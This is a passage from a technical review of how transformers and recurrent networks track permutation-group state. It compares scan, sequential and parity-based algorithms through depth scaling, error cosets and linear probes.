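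The eight-layer point is also the least secure. The comparison stops at inputs of 128 tokens. He and colleagues also trained on 256, but their training budget was too small at that length even for groups where order doesn't matter, so they left those runs out. The eight-layer n* of 110 is close to the 128-token limit, but accuracy fell below 90% before the inputs ended, so the cut-off can't fully explain the result. Even on inputs of 64 tokens, the eight-layer models' average accuracy on the final state was 0.886, so at least one run fell below 90%. If longer training would have raised the eight-layer figure, the true curve could still be exponential.

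None of the four candidate algorithms would make n* grow as L^1.9, but it is easy to invent one that comes close. Suppose each layer extends every position's segment product by a fixed number of updates and also moves the finished prefix forward by one segment. Segment length then grows in proportion to the number of layers, so n* grows with the square of the number of layers. Nobody has found this algorithm in a trained network, but it shows that growth between linear and exponential isn't necessarily a sign of a poorly trained scan.

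Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives nearly the same exponent when only its ends are compared, with four times as many layers tracking about 13 times as many tokens. But their fitted line gives only 31 tokens at eight layers and doesn't reach 110 until about 17 layers. He et al. used a slightly lower threshold, a different training schedule and far fewer sequences (about 2.6 million per model at lengths 64 and 128). The two groups studied the same problem at the same width and got tracked lengths that differ by more than a factor of three, so n* evidently depends on much besides the number of layers.

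### The height of n* and the shape of its curve

A large enough n* in a single model can rule out one update per layer. It does so for Li and colleagues' twelve-layer models and for He and colleagues' eight-layer models, which reached about 110 updates when one update per layer would have allowed only nine. One successful run is sufficient, regardless of how many other runs failed or which curve best fits the growth of n* with the number of layers.

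Lookup tables for larger blocks of updates don't help the eight-layer models either. Each layer would have to apply nearly 14 updates on average, and a table covering every combination of one A5 state and 14 updates would need about 5 × 10^26 entries.

But the size of n* can't rule out the hybrid described earlier, which merges for a few layers and then advances in fixed-size blocks. With five merging layers and blocks of 32, it would track 128 updates in eight layers.

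The other argument, based on the shape of the curve, can in principle detect such mixtures, because their growth becomes linear once the merging stops. A hybrid with four merging layers and blocks of 16 would track 48 updates at 6 layers, 192 at 15 and 336 at 24. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted values are 23, 85 and 313. The hybrid's values are close to these at 24 layers but about double them at 6 and 15, which counts against the hybrid.

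This second argument needs much stronger assumptions. Each point on a curve over depths comes from a separately trained network. The order of the training data alone can change which algorithm a model learns, so the best six-layer run and the best 24-layer run may use different algorithms. If they do, a smooth curve through both would not describe either one. The comparison also assumes that training brought the networks equally close to their capacity at every depth.

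Even if the tracked length grew perfectly exponentially with the number of layers, that wouldn't prove the model uses a scan. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, study layers whose updates give the same result in any order. A single layer of this kind can't represent A5, but a stack can, because each layer's updates may depend on what the layers below have computed. Heo and colleagues prove that log2 T + 1 such layers are enough for any word problem with sequences of up to T elements, which is about as many layers as a scan needs. The method is different, though, and in the worst case the size of the network's state grows roughly as m^T/T, where m is the number of different elements in the input. For all 60 elements of A5, this is impractical beyond a handful of updates, so the method matters mainly for short sequences and small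 sets of updates.

### Following links

An earlier task gave a much cleaner doubling. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) trained models on k-hop induction heads, where k is the number of hops, not updates per layer. The model reads a string of letters such as *baebcabebdea*. For one hop, it finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, *a*, and reports the letter after it, *b*. For two hops, it continues from that *b* to the previous *b* and reports the letter after it, *c*.

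A transformer can follow a chain of hops by repeated doubling, even though each hop seems to depend on the one before. If every position stores the destination j hops away, it can look up the destination stored there, which is 2j hops away. Sanford and colleagues prove that log2 k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for k hops. Assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computation, they also prove that the number of layers must grow logarithmically with k if the network isn't too wide.

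The trained models followed the formula closely. They had 2 to 6 layers, and the task used 100-token strings over four letters with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8, and six handled all 16. Each extra layer thus doubled the number of hops, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's models needed 4.8 more layers to double the length they could track. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate lookups in the proof, which is evidence about the mechanism that layer counts alone can't provide.

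The gap could be explained by the extra work each layer has to do on the word problem, where it must fetch a segment product and then multiply two permutations. On the k-hop task, it only has to fetch a pointer from the right place. Sanford and colleagues showed that training can find a doubling solution that uses every layer efficiently, but the same training might not find one for A5.

The number of hops can also overstate how many steps a query needs. On the 16-node cycle used by Sesodia and colleagues, 15 hops forward lead to the same node as one hop back, so no query needs more than eight steps. They therefore analysed the network's internal states only up to eight hops. They also checked that one of their looped models moved forward even when going backward was shorter, and repeated the accuracy comparison with 32 nodes, where going backward is never shorter for queries of up to 15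 hops.

### Changing the depth without changing the weights

Looped transformers let researchers vary the number of layers without comparing separately trained networks. They can run the same block of layers five times or fifty and measure the tracked length, n*, with the same weights. Each repetition would add a fixed number of updates to n* if the block tracks state step by step, and would double n* if it uses a parallel scan.

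In *Rotate the Loop* (2026), looped models of width 512 learned A5 while the number of repetitions varied randomly during training. Extra repetitions at test time improved accuracy on the final product for both the standard design and a modified one. This confirms that depth partly limited these models, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because a sequential loop and a scan would both improve with more repetitions. Identifying the algorithm would require measuring n* at each number of repetitions.

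Looping also makes a scan harder to learn. Each merge in a scan reaches twice as far back as the one before. Layers with separate weights can each learn one distance, but a repeated layer has to change its distance every time it runs. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with active positions. The layers follow the same rule in every round, going to the nearest active position on the left, and that position is farther away each time. However, each round takes eight layers. A looped model doesn't need active positions to move forward by a fixed distance, which may be why the looped models in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* advanced by a fixed number of positions per loop.

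More repetitions don't guarantee a longer n*. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) trained several transformers on S5 to compare with their own network, using 10,000 strings of up to 40 updates. They counted a test string as correct only if every state in it was right. At length 40, a six-layer transformer got 14.3% of strings right. A looped transformer with one repetition for every eight updates got 14.4%, and another with one for every update got 68.2%. At length 100 or more, none of the transformers got any strings right.

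The last looped model failed on strings of length 1,000 because the step it learned on short strings didn't stay accurate over many more repetitions. The model had enough depth for even the slowest sequential algorithm, since it looped 1,000 times.

*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) tests a network that has the scan built in, so its depth grows with the input. The network repeatedly combines neighbouring pairs with one learned operation until a single vector remains, which takes six rounds for a sequence of 40 items and nine for one of 500. After training on lengths up to 40, it was 100% accurate on lengths 41 to 500 in 18 of 21 finite-state tasks, and at least 96% accurate in the rest. This shows that a learned merge can remain accurate through more rounds than were used in training. It doesn't show that the operation could learn a non-solvable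 group, because the tasks don't include S5 or A5. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so even with a perfect merge it could track state only up to the length those layers allow.

### What else affects n*

A model may fail on longer sequences simply because it saw none in training, so training length is the most obvious influence on the tracked length. Merrill and Sabharwal first trained 24-layer models on sequences of up to 128. Those models tracked all 128, so the researchers trained three more with a maximum of 512. Without these runs, the training limit would have flattened the curve for the deepest models. In an extreme case from Heo and colleagues, one-layer transformers trained at length 128 got no sequence fully right at up to twice that length. This happened even on parity, which a single layer can compute in Liu and colleagues' construction.

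A model may also learn a different solution for each length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports signs of this on S5, where transformers learned "largely isolated solutions for each sequence length". Those models predicted only the final product. Training with a target at every position, as in the A5 experiments, makes this less likely because each sequence also trains the model on all shorter lengths.

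The accuracy threshold matters less when accuracy falls quickly beyond n*, as it did for Li and colleagues' models. Moving the threshold from 90% to 95% should then change n* by a few positions. Requiring a whole string to be right is much stricter. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy at each position would get only about 13% of 40-update strings entirely right, close to the score of He and Wu's six-layer transformer. Errors in state tracking are not independent, but the example shows why whole-string scores can't be plotted on the same curve as n*.

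Merrill and Sabharwal took the best of several runs at each depth, which makes sense for estimating what a network of that depth can learn. But they had eight runs at 24 layers, five at 6 and 12, and three at 9, 15 and 21. The best result tends to improve with more runs, so the extra runs at 24 layers may have made their curve somewhat steeper. Some runs also differed in batch size, which they believe sped up training without affecting the final result.

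The set of possible updates affects how many updates a single layer could plausibly apply. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, trained two-layer transformers on S5 with updates from a fixed set of 12 permutations instead of all 120. The models solved sequences of up to six updates, which requires three per layer. With 12 permutations, a lookup table for one state and three updates has only 207,360 entries, instead of about 207 million. A large k is therefore plausible for two-layer models, and n* alone isn't enough to distinguish it from merging.

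Tirosh and colleagues also tested whether these shallow models had not trained for long enough. The models were still limited to six updates after eight times the standard number of training steps, and even longer training brought no substantial improvement. Accuracy was at chance from 12 updates on. A model of the same depth that fed its output at each position back in at the next one solved every length up to 16, the longest in training. Two layers were evidently too few for this training method to get much further. The limit is close to the eight updates that He and colleagues found for two layers on A5.

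The evidence for deeper networks is less reassuring, because training can fall far short of what the layers allow. He and colleagues trained four-layer models on A4 × Z5, a solvable group that has 60 elements, like A5, but also has a constant-depth solution. The models never learned that solution. At length 128 they computed the part of the state that doesn't depend on the order of the updates and guessed among the four remaining candidates, so they were right a quarter of the time. On a group of 60 elements where order never matters, models of the same size were fully accurate at that length. When the final product was the only target, models failed on both groups, even at length 8.

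A measured n*, even the best of several runs, is therefore only a lower bound on what a network of that depth could do. It can rule out algorithms too slow to reach that length, but not faster ones, because the model may be running a faster algorithm inaccurately.

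## What the errors beyond the tracked length reveal

Beyond its tracked length, a model no longer gets the exact state right, but its answers may still be better than chance. S3 has six possible states, so random guesses would be right one time in six. If the model still computed the parity correctly, it would be right one time in three, because three states share each parity. Any such partial information that remains is evidence about how the model computes the state.

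### Parity after the state has gone

Li and colleagues measured the lengths at which their models' accuracy fell below 98% on the state and on its parity. The parity cutoff was longer than the state cutoff in the parity-associative models, on both S3 and S5, but the two were equal in the scan models.

Both results follow from the algorithms. When a scan runs out of layers, a late position holds the product of only its most recent updates. The first few updates, which are missing, are as likely to multiply to an odd permutation as to an even one, so the product has the right parity only half the time. A parity-associative model computes parity separately in a few early layers, so the parity can still be right at positions too late for the scan to cover fully.

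A sequential algorithm would also lose the parity and the rest of the state at once, because the updates it never reached have an unknown parity too. Equal cutoffs therefore suggest that a model has no separate parity count, but they don't distinguish a scan from a sequential algorithm. A later cutoff for parity doesn't show how the model tracks the rest of the state either. On S3, even a constant-depth solution could produce it, if the trained version lost the signed rotations before the parity. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* quotes Belinda Li as concluding that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". That conclusion depends not only on the cutoffs but also on the long sequences that these twelve-layer models handled and the evidence from inside them.

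The two kinds of model also learn in a different order. Li and colleagues followed one Pythia model of each kind through its training on S5. The parity-associative model first learned the parity over all 100 positions and then learned to predict the states, while the scan model improved at both together. This difference appears early enough that the researchers could classify later models after 10,000 training steps.

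The researchers also trained five GPT-2 models on S3 with sequences that grew from 10 permutations to 25, 50 and 100. They expected this to favour the scan because parity might be less useful on short sequences. Two models learned the scan and three learned the parity-associative algorithm. After training on 25 permutations, all five tracked both parity and state perfectly at that length, but only the scan models could then extend what they had learned to 50.

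How often each kind appears depends heavily on the training set-up. Zhang and Li trained 36 small transformers on S5 at each of three depths and sorted them by similar cutoffs. Parity tracking extended much further than state tracking in 33 of the 4-layer models, 28 of the 8-layer models and 31 of the 12-layer models, and none looked like a scan. When they trained the Pythia-160M architecture on S3 from random weights, parity came first in seven of eight 12-layer runs. That agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that Pythia models trained from scratch tend towards the parity-associative algorithm.

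### Which classes can be merged

Parity is only one kind of information a model might still retain. For example, it might retain the position of one object but not those of the other two. Subgroups describe all such cases.

A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is a group in its own right. S3 contains the subgroup H = {123, 213}, which consists of the identity and one swap. It also contains the subgroup of even permutations, {123, 231, 312}. For any state q, the *coset* Hq is the set of products hq, where h runs through H. The cosets of H = {123, 213} are

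{123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321}.

Both members of each coset have the same last digit, which gives the place of object C. A model that can't distinguish the two members can still locate C, but it can't determine which of the remaining places holds A and which holds B.

This knowledge is enough for a sequential algorithm. For example, if the state is 132 or 312 and the next update is 231, the new state is 213 or 123, and both put C in place 3.

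Merging two segments fails, as it did for object A in the eight-update example. Two neighbouring segments may both have products in {132, 312}, but 132 followed by 132 puts C in place 3, while 132 followed by 312 puts it in place 1.

Parity doesn't have this problem, because the even permutations form a *normal* subgroup. A subgroup H is normal if Hq and qH are the same set for every q. When H is the even permutations, both sets contain all the even permutations if q is even and all the odd ones if q is odd. The subgroup H = {123, 213} isn't normal, because for q = 132, Hq is {132, 312} and qH is {132, 231}.

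Zhang and Li give a short proof of their rule that only normal subgroups allow merging. Let N be the set of elements with the same summary as the identity, and take any n in N and any g in the group. Merging the summaries of g, n and g⁻¹ must give the same result as merging those of g, the identity and g⁻¹, whose product is the identity. So g n g⁻¹ is in N, which means N is normal.

If a model's wrong answers stay in the correct coset of a non-normal subgroup, the model can't have found that coset by merging summaries that each record only a coset of that subgroup. A scan could still find it by combining the prefix's coset with the full product of the next segment, which amounts to one large update. Tracking the coset of a normal subgroup, such as the parity of a permutation, is compatible with every algorithm, because a sequential one can do it too.

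A *commutator* is a product of the form x y x⁻¹ y⁻¹, which equals the identity exactly when xy = yx. In S3, taking x = 213 and y = 132 gives 231. The commutators generate a normal subgroup whose cosets form a group called the *abelianization*, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For S3, S4 and S5, the abelianization is parity. For A5 it is trivial, because the commutators generate the whole group and all 60 states fall into one coset.

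In A4, the group of even permutations of four objects, the abelianization is a count modulo 3 rather than parity. Four objects can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each even permutation moves these three pairings around a cycle by 0, 1 or 2 steps. When permutations are composed, their steps add modulo 3, whatever the order. The number of steps divides the 12 elements of A4 into three classes of four.

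### Accuracy levels set by the class size

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about 3.2 million parameters to predict the state at every position in sequences of 100 random elements from more than a dozen groups. They then examined positions 17 to 100, most of which lay beyond the tracked length.

An A4 model identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the right state only 24.98% of the time, no better than chance among the four states in the class. It split its output probability almost evenly among those four states and put only 0.05% elsewhere. A model of the same size, trained in the same way on an eight-element group where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, got the full state right 99.26% of the time.

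If each class contains f states, a model that can determine only the class should get the state right in 1/f of the cases where it gets the class right. The ranges measured across the training runs match this closely.

| Group | States | States per class | 1/f | State accuracy when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 (symmetries of a square) | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
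| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) (a group of 24 matrices) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

A4 and SL(2,3) have the same abelianization, with three classes, but the classes are twice as large in SL(2,3), and accuracy is half as high. The class itself was sometimes hard to learn. One S5 run got the parity right only 79% of the time, and the D4, A4 and SL(2,3) figures come from models trained for twice as long.

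In a separate analysis, Zhang and Li clustered the states for which a model gave similar average outputs, without specifying in advance which classes to look for, and then checked whether the clusters were cosets. Of 41 transformer checkpoints on nine groups, 38 confused some states with each other, and in all 38 the clusters were exactly the abelianization classes. The other three distinguished all the states.

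A network can find the abelianization class by counting, as it does with parity. These models can therefore keep this information at late positions without having computed any earlier state or segment product.

### Shuffling the updates

Zhang and Li call a model *order-blind* if its output depends only on how many times each element occurs among its updates. They show that, with three or more updates, such a model can always report a property of the product if and only if the property is the same for all members of each abelianization class.

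The proof compares the products x y z and x z y. An order-blind model must give the same answer for both, but they differ by a commutator:

x y z = (x z y)(y⁻¹ z⁻¹ y z).

Since x can be any element, so can the product x z y. The answer must therefore stay the same when any element is multiplied by any commutator, so it can depend only on the class. With two updates there is no free x, and an order-blind model's answer can depend on slightly more than the class. In S3, for instance, it can depend on whether two rotations cancel out, although the product is even either way.

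The counts can still make some members of a class more likely than others. For random updates from the whole group, Zhang and Li prove that the best possible order-blind accuracy after t updates exceeds 1/f by at most

(1 − 1/f) √((t+3)/2^(t+1)).

The actual advantage is usually much smaller than this bound. On A4, the best order-blind model would be right 50% of the time after three updates, 27% after eight and about 25.02% after 17. An order-blind model can therefore do essentially no better than 1/f at the positions in the table.

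To check whether the models ignored order, Zhang and Li shuffled the updates before each position and compared the outputs, using a measure that is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. In 28 runs on seven groups, the average change beyond the tracked length was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits. Within the tracked length, shuffling made a large difference.

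This is good evidence that any information the output still carries about the state beyond the tracked length comes from counting, but much weaker evidence about how the model computes the states it gets right. Suppose a scan has reached only the last 16 of 40 updates. With random updates, the product of the missing 24 is equally likely to be any element, so the product of the last 16 contains no information about the state. A well-trained model would learn to ignore it and spread its probability evenly. Its output would then barely change when the updates are shuffled, even if the model were running an unfinished scan.

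Coarser classes can also depend on order. In a different set-up with three layers and only odd permutations as updates, one S4 model learned a finer division into six classes of four states. These classes come from a normal subgroup and behave like S3, so they depend on order. The model tracked the exact state for six updates and the class almost perfectly for 20, and it still got the class right 72% of the time at position 100. Within the class, it picked the right state one time in four. In three runs that learned such order-dependent classes, shuffling changed the class predictions by 0.24 to 0.54 bits.

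Counting can also track state much better when the set of updates is limited. If the only updates to a square are a quarter-turn and one particular flip, its state depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of quarter-turns, the number of flips, and the number of quarter-turns at even-numbered positions. Three-layer models trained on such sequences were more than 99.9% accurate at lengths up to 100. Researchers who see a long tracked length with a small set of updates therefore need to check for a counting shortcut before they conclude that the model uses a scan.

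### Five million training steps on S4

More training may not have helped the models in the table. Zhang and Li trained one four-layer transformer on S4 for five million steps, or 1.28 billion sequences. Its tracked length, at a threshold of 75%, never exceeded 10 and ended at 9. Between positions 17 and 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it picked the right state 8.28% of the time, about the same as guessing among the twelve states with that parity. It didn't learn the six finer classes either. Its accuracy on them never rose above 34.1%, and knowing the parity alone gives 33.3%.

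This is the only S4 run that completed five million steps, as two others stopped early. More training did help on D4, where one run reached a tracked length of 37 after three million steps, but its tracked length had fallen back to 21 by five million.

A tracked length of 9 is too short to identify the algorithm. A four-layer scan could cover 16 updates at best, and a sequential algorithm that applies two updates per layer would cover 9. The run does show that a model can compute the parity at every position for millions of training steps without using it to compute the rest of the state.

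One possible explanation is that the training signal cancels out. Two sequences may have the same class but different states, so they push the model towards different members of the class. When Zhang and Li averaged this signal over related sequences in nine models on A4, SL(2,3) and S4, only 0.8% to 3.3% of it was left at position 40. But altering the gradients to counteract the cancellation didn't improve the tracked length, so they leave open whether cancellation is the cause.

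### Recurrent networks learn other classes

Recurrent networks carry a summary from one position to the next, so they can use cosets that a merging algorithm can't. Zhang and Li trained two common types, LSTMs and GRUs, with about as many parameters as their transformers. The clearest case is an LSTM on S5, whose accuracy was at first about 1/24, then 1/6, then 1/2, before it learned the task completely after about 3,850 training steps. Its errors show that it had learned the place of one object, then two, then three, and it never went through a stage of knowing only the parity.

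A5 gives the sharpest contrast because its only normal subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. A model that merges summaries therefore has no intermediate stage between tracking nothing and tracking the full state. But all six recurrent networks that learned A5 first went through a stage where they tracked the positions of two objects. This left three possible states, and accuracy was about one in three.

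Accuracy alone can't identify a subgroup, so Zhang and Li also examined the errors. In the S3 example, if a model tracks only the position of C and wrongly predicts p when the true state is q, then p = 213 q, so p q⁻¹ is always 213. The product in the other order, q⁻¹p, can be any of the three swaps, depending on q. Therefore p q⁻¹ lies in H for every error, but q⁻¹p does for only a third of them. If H is normal, both products lie in H for every error.

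For an S5 stage with one unresolved swap, the two predicted shares were 100% and 10%, and the measured shares were 99.2% and 9.9%. The prediction was the same for the A5 stages, where the measured shares averaged 97.2% and 9.8%. Swapping parts of the networks' internal state between runs confirmed that the networks carry these cosets forward as they process the input.

Ordinary transformers never showed this pattern. Zhang and Li checked five four-layer S5 models every 50 training steps, for a total of 7,430 checks, against each of the group's 156 subgroups. The only partial stage they found was parity. They did find a non-normal coset in an S4 transformer after adding a connection that fed the top layer's output at each position into the bottom layer at the next. It appeared again when they repeated the run from the same starting weights, but not in two runs from different starting weights.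 The feedback also increased the amount of computation, so the recurrence itself may not explain the result.

### How much the contrast says about transformers

The contrast fits the idea that transformers merge and recurrent networks step, but it was observed in particular training runs, and most of the census was exploratory. Recurrent networks don't always learn classes beyond the normal ones. With a higher learning rate, three GRUs on S5 stayed at parity. Mamba-2, which also keeps a running summary but updates it in a simpler way that allows parallel computation, learned only abelianization classes in the runs that learned any class well. A model can therefore process its input in order and still show only normal subgroups.

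Zhang and Li's algebra doesn't determine the implementation, and it applies only to exact summaries of the state. A network's vectors can contain much more, such as traces of individual updates.

Running out of layers is another reason why transformers might show only normal classes, whichever algorithm they use. If a transformer could follow object C for 40 updates, a wider network with the same number of layers could run three copies of it side by side, one for each object, and so track the whole state. Following one object therefore takes as many layers as tracking all of them, if width is no obstacle. Parity takes only a few layers at any length. A transformer that runs out of layers should therefore lose the individual objects along with the state but keep the parity, even if it had been applying the updates one at a time.

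The census could also have missed cosets at earlier positions, because it covered only positions 17 to 100. A four-layer sequential algorithm would have to apply at least four updates per layer to reach position 17. The analysis wouldn't have detected a transformer that tracked a single object for ten updates and then lost it.

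## What linear probes read at each layer

A model's answers depend only on what reaches its last layer, so two algorithms can give the same answers even if one has computed far more states than the other halfway through the network. Linear probes can count how many states each has computed by that point.

### Training a probe

The researcher picks a layer l, a position t and a target, such as the state s_t, then runs the frozen model on many sequences and records h(t,l) each time. For every possible value z of the target, the probe computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant:

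score(z) = w_z · h(t,l) + b_z.

A linear probe scores each possible value z using weights w_z and a constant b_z, then predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only these weights and constants, and the reported accuracy is measured on sequences not used in training. Li and colleagues train two probes at every layer, one for the state and one for its parity. The state probe has six scores on S3 and 120 on S5.

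The split between training and test data should keep whole sequences together. Zhang and Li fit their probes on 1,638 sequences and test them on 410 others. Sesodia and colleagues at first split individual queries, so questions about the same cycle of nodes could appear in both sets. They later repeated many measurements with whole prompts kept apart. Even with a clean split, the shortest prefixes in the test data also occur in training, because there are only 36 ordered pairs of S3 updates.

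Two controls show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself. One is a probe trained on shuffled labels. Sesodia and colleagues subtract its accuracy from the real probe's and call the difference *selectivity*. The other is the same probe on an untrained network. Its accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance on the 16-node cycle task. But in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which studies sequences generated by a hidden process, an untrained transformer showed nearly the same transitions between states as a trained one when the process was easy to observe.

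### The predicted curves

The state probe's accuracy, averaged over all T positions, depends on how many states the model has computed by layer l. A sequential algorithm that makes one update per layer has computed the states at positions 0 to l, or l+1 out of T, which Li and colleagues simplify to l/T. A scan has computed the states at positions 0 to 2^l − 1, a share of 2^l/T. In a constant-depth solution, the share jumps to 1 at a layer that doesn't depend on T. With T = 100, the formulas give 6% at layer 6 for the sequential algorithm and 64% for the scan.

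The measured accuracy will be higher, because the probe also guesses at unfinished positions. There, the vector holds either a single update or the product of the most recent ones, and with random updates neither contains any information about s_t. If a share p of the states is finished and the group has g elements, the expected accuracy is

p + (1 − p)/g.

At layer 6, this gives 22% compared with 70% on S3, and 7% compared with 64% on S5. In a parity-associative model, the probe has half as many candidates to choose from once the parity is available.

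The table shows the expected accuracy on S3 for T = 100, assuming that position 0 is finished from the start and parity becomes available at layer 2. It also includes a sequential algorithm with nine updates per layer, the fewest that let twelve layers cover 100 updates.

| Layer | Sequential, 1 per layer | Sequential, 9 per layer | Scan | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.2% | 32.5% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
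| 3 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 23.3% | 38.7% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 55.0% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| 6 | 22.5% | 62.5% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| 7 | 23.3% | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |

Up to layer 2, the expected accuracies of the scan and the slow sequential algorithm differ by less than one percentage point. The faster sequential algorithm starts ahead of the scan, is almost level with the parity-associative algorithm at layer 5, and falls behind the scan between layers 5 and 6. Accuracy at a single layer is therefore weak evidence, and its growth across layers is more useful. Advancing in blocks of nine adds 7.5 points per layer, while a scan doubles the number of finished states. The hybrid that merges for four layers and then advances in blocks of 16 is harder to distinguish from the scan. It matches the scan exactly up to layer 5, and at layer 6 its expected accuracy is 57%, compared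 with 70% for the scan.

### A measured straight line

Looped transformers are a real example of the sequential curve. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* applies the model's own output layer, rather than a trained probe, at every position after different numbers of loops. The accuracies below are for S5 models trained with one loop per update and tested on sequences of 32 updates.

| Loops | Measured accuracy | Predicted by l/T plus guessing |
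|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 13% |
| 8 | 26% | 26% |
| 12 | 38% | 38% |
| 16 | 51% | 50% |
| 24 | 78% | 75% |
| 32 | 99% | 100% |

The slope depended on how the models were trained. On S4, models trained with two loops per update finished about half a position per loop, and models trained with one loop for every four updates finished about four. Each loop contains at least two layers, so the rates per layer are lower. The experiment shows that reading states layer by layer can reveal a sequential solution when a network has one.

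### The state and parity curves in trained models

Li and colleagues found that the state probe's accuracy in their ordinary transformers rose roughly exponentially with depth, not in a straight line. This was true on both S3 and S5, for both the scan models and the parity-associative models.

The averaged curve is only moderate evidence for this. A scan over 100 updates needs seven doublings, and on S3 the first three barely raise accuracy above guessing. The visible rise spans about four layers, and many S-shaped curves could fit so few points.

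Breaking the results down by sequence length is more informative. Li and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the last position of S3 sequences with 5 to 100 updates. The maximum length at which the probes could read the final state grew exponentially with layer depth. If the model had used an algorithm that advanced in fixed-size blocks, that length would have grown by the same amount at each layer. However, Li and colleagues don't report a fitted growth rate, so growth between linear and exponential remains possible, as with the tracked lengths that He and colleagues measured at different depths.

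The parity probe separates the two kinds of model more clearly. In the parity-associative models, it succeeded at early to middle layers, well before the state probe did. In the breakdown by length, the state probe gave the correct S3 state a probability of one third from about layer 2, even on sequences whose exact state it couldn't yet read, as expected if only the parity was readable.

In some scan models, a linear probe could read parity only at the final layer. In others, it could not read parity at any layer, even though the model's output identified the state, which determines parity.

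A state probe can succeed where a parity probe fails because the parity probe is linear. If a model places the six states at the corners of a regular hexagon, with even and odd states alternating, a state probe can identify every corner because each one is the farthest point in some direction. A parity probe has to separate the even corners from the odd ones with one straight line, and the best line gets only four of the six right. A failed parity probe therefore doesn't prove that a scan model lacks parity information at that layer. However, the equal cutoffs for state and parity on long sequences are independent evidence that these models have no separate parity count.

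### Six states on a prism

Li and colleagues found that near the last layer of the parity-associative S3 models, the representations of the six states form a triangular prism. The even states are the corners of one triangle, the odd states are the corners of a parallel one, and each even state lies directly opposite an odd state. A state's position along the direction between the triangles gives its parity, and its position in the plane of its triangle gives the even-odd pair it belongs to. Parity and pair together identify the state.

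The pairs differed from one trained model to another. One possible pairing is

{123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321},

which are the cosets that give the place of object C. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with these pairs may have learned to build S3 from one particular swap and a rotation.

Such a pairing is easy to overinterpret, because any pairing that training happened to produce would look orderly. There are only six ways to match the three even states with the three odd ones. Three of them group the states by where a particular object is, and the other three by which object is in a particular place.

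The prism suggests how a parity-associative model could merge segments. The place of C can't be merged by itself, as the earlier coset example showed. But a position that has the parities of two prefixes can add them to get the parity of the segment between them. That parity and the segment's pair identify the segment's full permutation, which is enough to update the place of C. This would supply the combining rule that Li and colleagues left open, although nobody has shown that the trained models use it.

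The prism shape is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a suitable linear map can turn any six vectors in general position (spanning as many dimensions as six points can) into a prism. Li and colleagues' finding is stronger because the parity direction and the plane of the triangles are orthogonal in the model's own vectors.

For S5, a three-dimensional plot of the second-to-last layer of a parity-associative Pythia-160M model again showed parity along one axis. Along the other two, the states formed four clusters according to the position of the digit 1, which identifies the object now in first place, with the fourth and fifth objects sharing a cluster. Many different states overlapped, so the three dimensions showed only part of the state.

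### Earlier states at the final position

Researchers can also probe the final position for earlier states. This is a weak test of the sequential algorithm on the word problem, because each state appears at its own position and the final position doesn't have to hold s_0, s_1 and the rest in turn.

The test suits tasks in which all the computation happens at the final position, such as following links from a node named at the end. If the model works step by step, earlier nodes should become readable in earlier layers. Sesodia and colleagues found this pattern in looped transformers. When a four-layer block ran eight times on a four-hop query, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer appeared by layer 16. A two-layer block that ran 16 times finished eight hops by the twelfth repetition in two of three runs, and the remaining repetitions made no further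 nodes readable.

By contrast, in an ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved the same task, probes could read only the starting node of the path in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. Similarly, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found no layer-by-layer order when it probed CodeLlama-13B for the earlier contents of a box.

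The late burst is evidence against gradual, step-by-step tracking at the final position, but earlier layers could have combined links at other positions, which the probes didn't cover. In the third run of the looped model, the answer appeared by the tenth repetition even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable. When the intermediate steps don't become readable in sequence, the network may have taken another route or encoded them in a form the probe couldn't read.

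### Segment products

The most specific target for detecting a scan is a segment product that doesn't reach back to a_0. Let g be the product of the last m updates at position t, where m is no larger than t. The state is then

s_t = s_{t−m} g.

With random updates from the whole group, s_{t−m} is equally likely to be any element, whatever g is. The current state s_t and its parity therefore give no information about g, so a probe that finds g can't be getting it from them.

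A scan has to compute products of consecutive updates, so a linear probe at position 99 should be able to read the products of the last 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates after layers 1 to 6, respectively, and the state s_99 only after layer 7. In a sequential algorithm that applies one update per layer, position 99 holds only its own update, a_99, and, much later, s_99. The constant-depth solution for S3 counts from the start of the sequence and doesn't need these intermediate products.

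| Probe target | Sequential, 1 per layer | Scan | Constant depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_t at position t | from layer t | from layer log2(t+1), rounded up | from a fixed layer |
| Parity of s_t | no earlier than the state | no earlier than the state | from a fixed layer |
| Product of the last 2^l updates, short of a_0 | not needed | from layer l | not needed |

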